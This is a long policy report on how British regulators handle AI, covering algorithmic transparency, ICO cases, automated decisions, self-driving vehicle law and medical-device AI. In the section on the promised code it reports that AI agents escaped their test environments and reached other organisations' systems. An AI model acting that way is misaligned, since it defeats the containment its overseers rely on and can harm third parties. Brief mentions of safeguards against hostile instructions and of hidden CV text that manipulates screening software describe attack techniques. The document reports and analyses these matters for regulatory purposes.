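Roger Taylor, who apologised for the exam results as Ofqual's chair, also chaired the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In November 2020 the Centre published its review of bias in algorithmic decisions, which covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. The review recommended that ministers require public bodies to disclose any algorithm with a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals, whereas Bridges had needed to sue to find out how the police were using their algorithm.

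Ministers began with a voluntary scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, launched in November 2021. It is a template that a public body fills in and publishes to describe an algorithmic tool. In the first part, the body briefly tells the general public what the tool does and why the body uses it. In the second, it identifies the responsible team and any outside supplier, explains how the tool fits into the decision and where a human checks it, and describes the data behind the tool, the impact assessments, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them.

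Few public bodies adopted the standard voluntarily. In February 2024 the government announced that the standard would be mandatory for departments, and that it intended to extend the requirement to other public bodies later. The requirement was government policy, with no Act behind it and no penalty for departments that did not comply. By November 2024 the register held nine records, and the *Guardian* found that no department had added one since the announcement. The Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025, and more followed that year.

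The count was low for a government that was urging its officials to use AI. In a National Audit Office survey in 2023, 37 per cent of the 87 government bodies that replied said they were already using AI. Some of the systems that most needed a record became known in other ways. In December 2024 a freedom of information request revealed an internal assessment of software that the Department for Work and Pensions used to flag possible fraud in claims for benefit advances. The assessment had found that the software treated people differently by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said, as Ofqual had, that a human always took the final decision.

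### Enforcement against technology companies

Private companies do not have to publish such records, so the ICO has had to investigate the companies itself. In May 2022 it fined Clearview AI, an American company, about £7.5 million. Clearview had collected more than 20 billion images of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. The ICO also ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. In October 2023 a tribunal overturned both decisions because Clearview's customers were by then all foreign law enforcement and security bodies, whose activities the tribunal held to be outside the GDPR. The Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025, ruling that having foreign governments as clients did not exempt a private company from British law. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider the rest of Clearview's appeal.

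The ICO got a quicker result from Snap, which had added a chatbot called My AI to Snapchat, an app popular with teenagers. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary notice saying that Snap might have failed to assess the risks to children's privacy properly. Snap wrote a much fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. But My AI had been available to British users for over a year by then, and the law had not required Snap to show the regulator anything before launch.

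The ICO then tried supervising the main developers as a group. On 8 October 2026 it reported that ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, had changed their practices or promised to. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) summarises the problems the ICO had found. Some developers had not shown that they needed the personal data they trained on, or had not considered less intrusive sources. Others were vague, saying for instance that training data "may incidentally include personal data". Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) explains that an eleventh company, Elon Musk's X.AI, was not included because the ICO had paused that work after opening a formal investigation into its chatbot Grok.

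Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* reports the ICO's position that a model may itself fall under data protection law if somebody could extract personal data from it. This could have large consequences, because people have rights to see and erase their data, and developers cannot easily find one person's data in a trained model, let alone remove it. The ICO conceded that current training methods made complying with the law technically difficult, and said it was raising the problem with the government.

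### The 2025 Act and the promised code

Parliament had meanwhile loosened the rule on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Most of the Act's data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to a notice reproduced with the ICO's *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026). The old restrictions still broadly apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other data, an organisation can automate decisions on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds, including its own legitimate interests.

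In exchange it must provide four safeguards, which Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) lists as transparency, representations, human intervention and contestability. The lender in the earlier example no longer needs consent or a contractual reason to automate its refusals, but it has to tell applicants about the decision and give them a human review if they ask. This protects people who know about the review and have time to use it. The Act also wrote the test of "meaningful human involvement" into law, which should make token approval harder to defend, but it lets ministers specify by regulation what counts.

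Much will depend on the statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which was still unfinished in early December. The ICO has been under pressure to help industry. In January 2026 two cabinet ministers asked it for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", according to the ICO (2026). In July it described a proposed sandbox where companies could test ideas with temporary relief from parts of data protection law.

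The next month journalists asked the ICO about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. The ICO said in a statement, quoted in ITPro's *Reports*, that it had regular supervisory contact with both companies, knew of the incidents and was "monitoring developments closely". It did not announce an investigation. By October it had made enquiries with both companies, Meta and AISI, and had begun collecting evidence on agents for the code and for separate guidance. It said a company could not excuse poor compliance by pointing out that an agent had acted on its own. Malcolm (2026), a blog post by an ICO director titled *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, gave spring 2027 as the date for the guidance on agents, which were already on sale.

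### Whether the existing law is enough

The ICO, Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that they thought existing law largely covered discrimination and similar harms from AI, but that they lacked the money and staff to enforce it. The equality commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair said was equivalent to a 35 per cent cut. The regulators wanted better coordination among themselves rather than a new AI regulator.

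Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, had told the same committee in November 2025 that the new Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making". That is too strong, given the four safeguards, but the regulators' argument that existing law makes a new one unnecessary is weaker if Parliament is relaxing existing law at the same time. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* raised a different doubt about the October report. The law already covered the practices that worried the ICO, but it was unclear what would happen if a very large company ignored it.

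The regulators have the better case on decisions about individuals. The Royal Free, Ofqual and South Wales Police all had legal duties that covered what they did, and the ICO might have caught the problems sooner with more staff. The argument does not extend to the most capable models. All three regulators told the committee that their powers apply when somebody uses AI, and that they cannot approve or refuse a product beforehand. Data protection law also applies only to personal data. A model's explanation of how to make a pathogen more infectious need not contain any, so the ICO would have no grounds for keeping that model off the market.

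## Self-driving vehicles

British officials have long had the power to stop a new car model from going on sale, a power the ICO does not have over AI systems. Nobody can register a new model for the road until its brakes, steering and other equipment have passed technical approval. Parliament built on this system in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the only full safety regime it has written for an AI product. By December 2026 the central part of the Act was still not in use, and ministers had not authorised any vehicles under it.

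### From a code to an Act

The Department for Transport published a code of practice in July 2015 for companies that wanted to test automated vehicles on public roads. Officials had concluded that existing law allowed such trials as long as a test driver was ready to take over and accepted responsibility for the vehicle. The code advised companies to train these drivers, insure the vehicles and fit data recorders. It was not binding, but after an accident a court could consider a company's failure to follow it. The department has since revised the code, and Mondaq's legal overview *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* describes it as one of the ways the government still encourages trials.

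The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay the victim first when a car that is driving itself hits someone. Motor insurance had covered the liability of a person driving, so the victim might otherwise have had to sue the manufacturer and prove that the software was defective. After paying, the insurer can recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. It can refuse or reduce a claim by an owner who tampered with the software or failed to install an update that they should have known was critical to safety.

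The criminal law was harder, because offences such as dangerous driving require a driver. Ministers asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission to review the law on self-driving vehicles. The Lords AI committee had wanted a review of liability for AI in general, but this one covered only vehicles. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the commissions consulted three times between November 2018 and December 2020, held over 350 meetings and analysed over 400 written responses. They made 75 recommendations in January 2022, and the government adopted their main design that August.

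The bill became law on 20 May 2024, two days before Rishi Sunak called a general election. *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, described the bill's passage as fairly uncontroversial and predicted that self-driving cars would probably be on British roads by 2026.

### What the Act requires

The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it passes the self-driving test in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The vehicle must be able to drive itself without a person watching the road, ready to step in immediately. It must do so to an "acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Officials judge the vehicle for particular places and conditions, so a car might pass for dry motorways but not for icy lanes.

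The term "acceptably safe" is too vague on its own, so the transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer with these vehicles than without them. British law already judges human drivers by much the same standard, treating driving that falls below it as careless and driving that falls far below it as dangerous. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

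Authorisation comes on top of the older technical approval, which allows an owner to register the car. Authorisation moves legal responsibility for the driving from the person in the driving seat to a company known as the authorised self-driving entity, which could be the carmaker or the software developer. The company must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to keep the vehicle up to standard for as long as the authorisation lasts. A driverless taxi also needs a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during journeys.

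The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" when the self-driving feature is on, and prosecutors cannot charge them over how the car drives. The user must still be awake, fit to drive and able to take over, and remains responsible for duties such as insurance and children's seatbelts. The car may issue a "transition demand", a warning to take control within a set time. A user who ignores it loses the immunity when the time runs out, but the car must still be able to deal with the situation safely.

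Officials depend heavily on the company for evidence, since it holds the data and knows the software. The minister can require it to collect data, share them with the government and insurers, and produce employees for interview, including those who live abroad. A company that gives false safety information, or withholds information it had to provide, commits a crime, and so does a senior manager who consented. The maximum sentence is five years, rising to 14 if accurate information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures somebody. The Law Commissions had recommended new offences because they found gaps in the law on fraud, corporate manslaughter and workplace safety.

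### A collision in 2028

Suppose the whole system is working in 2028. A woman is reading a newspaper while her car drives up the M1 with an authorised motorway feature switched on. The car changes lanes, hits a motorcyclist and breaks his leg.

Her insurer pays the motorcyclist under the 2018 Act. He has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anybody was careless. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the company responsible for the car. To do so, it will need the car's data to find out whether the feature was on, what the sensors detected and whether the car had asked the woman to take over. Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London* expects these questions to become central to claims. As of September 2026, insurers' access to such data was still one of the main unsettled issues, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The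 Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The police cannot prosecute the woman for the lane change. If the car had told her to take control and she had carried on reading until the time ran out, they could prosecute her for what happened next.

The transport secretary's officials investigate the company, asking whether the manoeuvre would have been an offence if a person had made it. They must assume that nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind, so they need not consider intent. If it was an offence, the transport secretary can fine the company or order it to correct the fault or compensate those affected. The transport secretary can also suspend the authorisation on suspicion alone while officials investigate, and withdraw it if they confirm the breach. The company has a right of appeal. Suspending the authorisation of a whole type of car would affect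 more people than disqualifying a human driver, because all the owners would have to drive their cars themselves again.

An inspector investigates separately to find out what caused the crash. Inspectors can demand data, enter premises and see evidence the police have collected, much like those who investigate air and rail accidents. They may recommend changes in their reports but may not give an opinion on blame, in the hope that engineers will be more open with somebody who is not trying to punish them. One weakness is that the transport secretary, whose department also promotes the industry, authorises the vehicles, punishes the companies and appoints the inspectors.

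### Pilots with drivers still in them

Keir Starmer's government began work on the detailed rules in June 2025, with papers on the safety principles and on advertising. It also promised driverless taxis in London by spring 2026. Ministers could not yet authorise vehicles under the 2024 Act, so they set up the pilot scheme using other powers, which Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* describes. A vehicle must be on a list kept under the 2018 Act. Its operator needs a special order exempting the vehicle from rules it cannot meet, such as the one against leaving a vehicle unattended with the engine running. To carry paying passengers, the operator also needs a permit under a part of the 2024 Act that took effect on 15 May 2026.

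Applications opened a week later. The Department for Transport noted in *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026) that local transport authorities would have to consent. In London, that authority is Transport for London (TfL), which already licenses taxis and minicabs.

Uber and Wayve, a British developer, began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, with a driver in every car. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that TfL had licensed the cars as ordinary minicabs, so the driver was legally responsible throughout. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of the new permit process. *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) reports that the app had 12 of these cars and 45,000 other drivers.

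Anonymous sources had blamed the delay on TfL, which had not published the guidelines companies needed. Kersley thought the causes were more complex, and listed minor technical problems, a power struggle at City Hall and infighting at TfL. In October the guidelines still had no publication date, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee had some sympathy with TfL, which can consent to a service or refuse it but cannot license it, and wanted ministers to give TfL the licensing power. In November, Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* reported that the mayor had asked for a cap on the number of vehicles.

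Ministers now aim to have the full framework operating in the second half of 2027. They plan to lay the safety principles before Parliament that year, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, and still have to consult on much of the remaining framework. The advertising rules will take effect first. From 7 January 2027, it will be an offence to promote a vehicle as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless ministers have authorised the vehicle, punishable by up to two years in prison, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026). No carmaker will be able to use the words at first, because ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves the principles.

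### Measuring "safe enough"

The Department for Transport published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026. They describe good driving as obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably and taking particular care around the people most at risk. Some people had asked for a numerical target instead, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Officials replied in the consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), that early deployments would be too small to show whether a vehicle had met such a target.

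A rough calculation supports them. Assume about 1,600 deaths a year on Britain's roads and 330 billion miles of traffic, which is close to recent figures. That makes roughly one death for every 200 million miles. If a self-driving fleet were exactly as dangerous as existing traffic, its chance of covering m million miles without a death would be:

e^(−m/200)

This falls to 5 per cent when m is 600. A fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that it was safer than existing traffic. The 12 cars in London might drive 600,000 miles a year, assuming a high figure of 50,000 miles each, so they would need a thousand years. A fleet of 1,000 would need 12 years. The law also requires more than matching the safety of existing traffic, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. If careful and competent drivers had half as many deaths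 per mile, the distance would double.

Serious injuries are easier to measure because they are more common, at about 28,000 a year, or one for every 12 million miles. By the same reasoning, 36 million miles without one would be enough, which a fleet of 1,000 cars could cover in about nine months. But ministers must decide whether the cars are safe before they let a developer run a fleet of that size without drivers.

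American data supply some of the missing evidence. Waymo, a sister company of Google that is testing cars in London, reported 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* gives a later figure of 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over 220 million miles. This is good evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths, since even average British traffic would cause only about one death over that distance. The figures also compare Waymo with average drivers in American cities, and the London Assembly committee doubted that the results would apply to London's more complex streets. Under the draft principles, any comparison with human drivers should use similar places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, which partly meets this objection.

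A good average can also hide a particular fault. California banned Waymo from its motorways on 11 November 2026, days after three of its cars had driven into a construction zone. The company had recalled 3,900 cars in June over a similar problem, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. Californian officials acted without waiting to see whether the fault would raise the injury rate. Cars that run the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake, which is a strong argument for judging vehicles by how they behave, as the British draft does.

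### Objections to the careful driver

The Law Commissions had put forward three possible safety standards. A vehicle could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but agreed on little else, and the commissions left the choice to ministers. When ministers proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56 per cent of respondents were in favour and 39 per cent were against.

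Many objectors think the standard is too low. The department summarised their case in a paper that accompanied the draft, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). They argue that a machine does not get tired or drunk and can have better sensors than a person, so matching a good driver seems unambitious. Some respondents thought the standard implied that the government accepted the present number of deaths, and others thought the public would forgive a machine less readily than a person. One suggestion was that vehicles should be ten times safer than human drivers.

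Officials replied that a careful driver is already better than an average one, that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that demanding one would delay the safety benefits and depart from a United Nations regulation due in early 2027. techUK agreed, calling the standard "genuinely demanding" in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. The argument about measurement is weaker than it looks, because the department has no numerical definition of a careful and competent driver either. The argument about delay is stronger, provided that ministers raise the standard as the technology improves. The Act makes this fairly easy, because a revised statement takes effect after 40 days unless either House votes against it.

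Other critics called the standard vague. Courts have never fixed an absolute level of careful driving, and members of the public at government workshops found the phrase ambiguous. Officials have responded by adapting the framework that driving examiners use. This gives them something to test, but an examiner who watches a learner handle a few junctions can assume ordinary human judgement everywhere else, whereas software may drive well for an hour and then fail to handle a row of traffic cones. Some respondents also complained that the plans relied too much on manufacturers' own safety evidence, and compared them unfavourably with the regulation of medicines.

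The lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne, responding for the firm Stewarts in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, had narrower complaints. They thought a duty to be "considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists was weaker than the standard it was supposed to support, and noted that the draft did not expressly cover resistance to hacking. The department intends to deal with hacking elsewhere in the framework. Although techUK supports leaving hacking out of the principles, it wants a public guide showing where each concern is covered, so that people do not mistake an omission for a lack of protection.

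### Why Parliament could act, and what the wait cost

Parliament knew what it was regulating because a self-driving car has one task, a maker and a place where it operates, and officials can describe its failures using familiar traffic law. Parliament could also build on the agencies that already approved vehicles and tested drivers, just as regulation of medical software could build on the medicines regulator. Insurers and victims also needed to know who would pay.

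The companies also had a commercial reason to want the law, because they could not run driverless taxis at scale while the rules were written for vehicles with drivers. The Act imposed duties on them but also opened their market. techUK has praised the resulting regime as one of the most comprehensive in the world. Developers of general-purpose models can release them without permission, so they have much less to gain from legislation. This may be one reason why Britain still has no law on such models.

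If ministers keep to their present timetable, full operation will come twelve years after the first code. The delay has probably led to few additional deaths so far. On the assumptions above, a fleet of 1,000 cars that never killed anyone would prevent about one death every four years, and early fleets would not have been much larger. The loss of life would become serious if large fleets were ready before the rules were.

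The greater loss is that Britain has almost no experience of its own with cars driving without anyone at the wheel, so ministers will have to judge the first applications largely on simulations, supervised trials and figures from American cities. They have at least been able to watch California deal with faults first. Much of the delay also came after Parliament passed the Act. The Act passed just over two years after the Law Commissions' report, and ministers will have needed at least three more years to write the rules that bring it fully into use.

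## AI as a medical device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) could start regulating AI without a new Act because the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 already covered software and required makers to show that their products were safe before selling them. But the regulations suited software badly because they were designed for products that would stay the same once on sale. The agency's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said the framework had developed largely around products such as hip replacements, stethoscopes and plasters, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*.

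### Who checks what

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. The main evidence of that intention is the maker's claims, instructions and advertising. An app sold for calculating doses is a device, but a spreadsheet does not become one because a nurse calculates a dose on it.

The regulations sort devices into four classes by risk. Plasters are in Class I, hearing aids in Class IIa, ventilators in Class IIb and hip replacements in Class III. Makers of most Class I devices declare that their products meet the rules and register with the MHRA. For the higher classes, a maker needs a certificate from an approved body, an organisation that the MHRA has authorised to inspect companies and their evidence. The MHRA does not normally examine the product, whereas the transport secretary will have to authorise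 self-driving vehicles.

Much diagnostic software is in Class I because Great Britain still classifies it under rules written for electrical equipment. A diagnostic device belongs in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", and software that fits none of the specific rules goes in Class I. A company can therefore argue that its program belongs in Class I because it only supports a doctor, who makes the diagnosis. DeepMind registered its kidney app, Streams, in Class I. The EU largely closed this gap in 2021, when it began to put software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or above. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules, but Great Britain kept the old ones. Tests on blood or tissue have their own categories, and the makers of most of these tests also certify themselves.

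Software that generates text makes "direct diagnosis" even harder to define. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) gives the example of a patient with a low haemoglobin reading. A program that tells her she appears to have iron deficiency anaemia seems to be diagnosing her, and one that only points out the low reading does not, but she might respond the same way to both.

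### Rules for a product that changes

The MHRA started to adapt its rules in September 2021, when it announced its *Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme* (2021). In October 2022 it published a roadmap with eleven work packages, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Some packages dealt with questions about all medical software, such as what counts as a device and which class it belongs in, while others were specific to AI. Officials named the package on models that change Project Ship of Theseus, after the ancient puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners replace every plank.

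The MHRA chose to regulate AI as a kind of software, without a separate law. This was sensible, because a badly written formula can miss a disease as easily as a badly trained model. But some planned reforms, including stricter risk classes, needed new regulations, and the agency relied on guidance in the meantime.

In October 2023 the MHRA and the American and Canadian regulators jointly published principles for updating a model after approval through a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version must achieve. The approved body reviews the plan along with the product, and the maker can then carry out the listed changes without a new review each time. Under the principles, makers should keep a plan narrow, match it to the risk, support it with evidence, be open with users about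 it and maintain it for as long as the product is in use. Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI* points out that the principles were not law. The United States had given such plans a legal basis in December 2022.

Since 16 June 2025, regulations in Great Britain have required manufacturers to monitor their devices in use. They must plan how to collect evidence about a device's performance, review that evidence regularly and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. These duties apply even to Class I products that nobody outside the company checked before sale.

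### A program that reads head scans

Suppose a company makes a program that looks for bleeding on CT scans of the head. If the company says the program tells doctors whether a patient has a bleed, the program offers direct diagnosis and belongs in Class IIa. If the company says only that the program moves urgent scans up the radiologist's queue, it may try to argue for Class I. The company chooses the first description. An approved body inspects the company's quality controls and clinical evidence and issues a certificate. The company then registers the program and sells it to hospitals.

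A year later the company retrains the program on scans from more hospitals. It must decide whether the change is significant, because the approved body must assess significant changes before release. The guidance on this is old, and the MHRA found that approved bodies were still working out how to apply it to AI, often case by case. Panakeia, whose software reads images of bowel tumour tissue, examined the problem using two versions of its product. The second version performed better after the company had refined its data, but it had the same purpose, claims and risk class. Panakeia concluded that existing rules could in principle deal with such an update, but that the guidance left too much doubt. Companies may therefore resubmit the whole product out of caution and delay an improvement, or carelessly release a change that needed checking.

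Sometimes the important change is in how a hospital uses the software. If the hospital stops asking a radiologist to confirm each result, nobody catches the program's mistakes, even though the code is the same.

Then a hospital replaces its scanner, the images look slightly different, and the program misses a bleed. Doctors give the patient a blood-thinning drug and she dies. The company must report the death to the MHRA within ten days of learning of it. The limit is 15 days for most other serious incidents and two days for a serious threat to public health. The company must also investigate and, if necessary, warn other hospitals. When it corrects the program, it must decide again whether the change is significant.

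All this depends on someone connecting the death with the software. Hospital staff can report a fault through the Yellow Card scheme, best known for collecting reports of medicines' side effects, but many clinicians did not know that it covered AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. A radiologist who notices that the software missed a bleed may just correct the scan report and not file a Yellow Card. The rules work best when a device fails visibly, and a model that gets slightly worse every month may never cause an incident that anyone recognises.

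### The AI Airlock

In April 2024 the MHRA opened the AI Airlock, a sandbox in which companies and officials try out products together to find where the rules don't work. The pilot included a program that used verified sources to suggest treatments to doctors and gave no answer if it had too little information. For the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, the agency chose seven products from 51 applications.

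| Product | Task | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes of consultations | When does note-taking become clinical advice? | About 39% of real notes showed signs of content outside the product's purpose, or 20% with safeguards on |
| Nu and Aegis | Weight-loss chatbot and monitoring | When does wellness support become medical? | Features that are low-risk individually can add up to a medical device |
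| Safe Summarisation | Drafts hospital discharge summaries | Can monitoring control updates? | A plan can block updates that fail set checks, but automated scoring is not enough without clinicians |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | How can a maker monitor a product for a rare disease? | With few patients and uncertain diagnoses, reliable warning signs are hard to define |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by urgency | How can a maker detect bias between skin tones? | Good overall results can hide poor results for one group |
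| PANProfiler Colorectal | Reads bowel tumour slides | How should makers measure accuracy and handle updates? | The right measure depends on whether a reliable reference test exists |
| Octopath | Reads cancer slides | How can anyone judge software that sees more than pathologists do? | It found 32% more dividing cells than they did, many of them probably real |

TORTUS tested two safeguards, first in a virtual environment and then in real use. One removed invented content and worked in both settings. The other was meant to stop users from manipulating the model with hostile instructions. It kept the model closer to its purpose in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because the doctors were not trying to manipulate the model. A regulator who saw only the virtual results would have overestimated the second safeguard.

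The trial also raised doubts about human checking, the safeguard makers of medical AI most often rely on. TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision in real use, or roughly one error in 90, and doctors conceded that their own transcription might be no better. But participants expected people to check less carefully as they grew to trust a product, so human checking may be a weaker safeguard for a very accurate program than for a mediocre one. Some suggested monitoring how long doctors spend on each note and how much they edit it.

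In a hypothetical example, a program detects 95 per cent of skin cancers in patients with lighter skin and 70 per cent in patients with darker skin, who account for one cancer in 20. Its overall detection rate is 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 70, or 93.75 per cent. A maker that monitored only the overall rate would see a figure little more than one point below the rate for lighter skin, even though the program missed 30 per cent of cancers in patients with darker skin, compared with 5 per cent in patients with lighter skin.

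These findings are better evidence about the rules than about the products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* shows that the makers carried out the tests and analysed the results themselves. Four of the seven products were tested only in simulations.

### Too slow or too weak

The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, with no statutory powers. Alastair Denniston, a hospital consultant, chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's patient safety commissioner, was deputy chair.

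On 11 June 2026 the agency published two reports for the Commission, one on a call for evidence that drew 761 responses and one on wider research with patients, staff and industry. Some 73 per cent of respondents to the call disagreed that the current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). In each group of respondents, between 77 and 88 per cent thought the law on liability was insufficient or had significant gaps, as Mondaq reports. Most respondents wanted significant reform but not a complete overhaul. People who answer such a call have usually thought about the subject and often want change, so these results do not represent doctors or patients in general.

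In its response to the findings, the industry group techUK complained that regulators were classifying too much AI as medical devices, and it wanted a fast track for low-risk products. It also argued that unclear liability made people afraid to use the technology.

Both complaints can be right, because they are mostly about different products. A company with a Class IIa scan reader may have to wait for an approved body to assess an improvement that would help patients. A company that puts its program in Class I can sell it without any outside check, and experts advising the Airlock noted that nobody verifies the company's statement of intended purpose. Putting every product through the full process would add the missing check but make the delays worse. The case for stricter entry is strongest for Class I diagnostic software, and the case for speed for small updates to products that an approved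 body already knows.

### What the Commission recommended

The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. It wanted a new classification system to deal with self-declared Class I software, some of which might need more than registration, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It also backed change control plans, and fines for makers that break the rules.

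The Commission's most novel proposal was staged authorisation, which it compared to a learner driver's L-plates. Selected hospitals would use a new model under close supervision, and the maker would have to show that it worked there before getting fuller authorisation. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) adds that the public should be able to look up a device's safety record, including any incidents. Staged authorisation would give the regulator evidence that laboratory tests cannot, as the TORTUS trial showed, but it would also expose patients to a product before anyone had fully established its safety. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale.

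The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, but none changed the law immediately. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists the first deadlines: draft guidance on change control plans by the end of December 2026, then a consultation on classification and a full timetable by spring 2027. The agency will have had the classification problem on its agenda for more than five years before this consultation opens.

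Ministers had also published draft regulations in 2026 that would give change control plans a legal basis, but only for products that an approved body oversees. Panakeia's bowel cancer software would not qualify, because its maker certifies it. The Health Bill could bring a bigger change. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), it would let ministers create a licensing system in which the MHRA might assess devices itself, without relying on approved bodies.

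### Chatbots and note-takers

A general chatbot is usually not a medical device, even if people ask it about their symptoms. The MHRA said in 2023 that a language model was unlikely to qualify if its developer intended it for general use and made no medical claims. A person with chest pain can therefore get advice from a chatbot that no medical regulator has assessed. If another company built an app on the same model and advertised the app for assessing chest pain, the app would be a medical device.

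The agency has taken a similar approach to AI note-takers, which around 40 per cent of British GPs reportedly use. According to HTN, its recent guidance says that products intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not devices under the current rules. This reduces paperwork for makers of simple tools. But the agency's own trial of one note-taker, TORTUS, had found signs that it went beyond its purpose in a fifth of notes, even with safeguards on.

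The same trial suggested a better test, which is to judge a product mainly by what it does and how people would use it. Workshop participants did this once they had a specific product in front of them, although they gave weight to disclaimers when discussing intended purpose in the abstract. The government now plans to consult on taking a product's functions, design and setting into account. It has also promised guidance on AI devices sold directly to consumers and on general-purpose models inside regulated products. None of these plans yet commits the government to regulating general chatbots as devices.

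## The 2023 white paper and regulation by sector

In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper arguing that the law should mostly regulate AI at the point of use, when somebody applies it to a task such as diagnosing a patient or assessing a borrower, and that the regulator that already knows the field should enforce it. The MHRA similarly decides whether software is a medical device mainly from the purpose its maker intends. Keir Starmer's ministers kept the white paper's approach for nearly all AI, and Andy Burnham's have not replaced it.

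### From six principles to five

Boris Johnson's government published the National AI Strategy in September 2021, which Taylor Wessing (2023) describes as a ten-year plan to "make Britain a global AI superpower". Until then ministers had left AI to sector regulators, as the Lords committee advised in 2018, but the strategy reopened the question. Officials worried that regulators might contradict each other, and that data protection law might become the default framework for AI, even for problems unrelated to personal data. They promised a white paper on AI regulation for early 2022 but published it about a year late.

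Ministers chose regulation by sector again in a short policy paper in July 2022, eleven days after Johnson announced his resignation. They proposed six principles for regulators to apply flexibly and asked them to consider guidance and voluntary measures before anything stricter.

The white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), followed on 29 March 2023. Its authors merged the separate principles on safety and technical security, which left five. One of their own examples was a recruitment company that uses software to shortlist job applicants. For such a company, the principles would mean roughly the following:

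- Safety, security and robustness: the software should work reliably, and applicants should not be able to manipulate it with hidden text in a CV.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: applicants should know that the company uses the software, and the company should be able to explain how it ranks them.
- Fairness: the software should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine anyone's legal rights.
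- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who is responsible for the software at each stage.
- Contestability and redress: a rejected applicant should have some way to challenge the decision.

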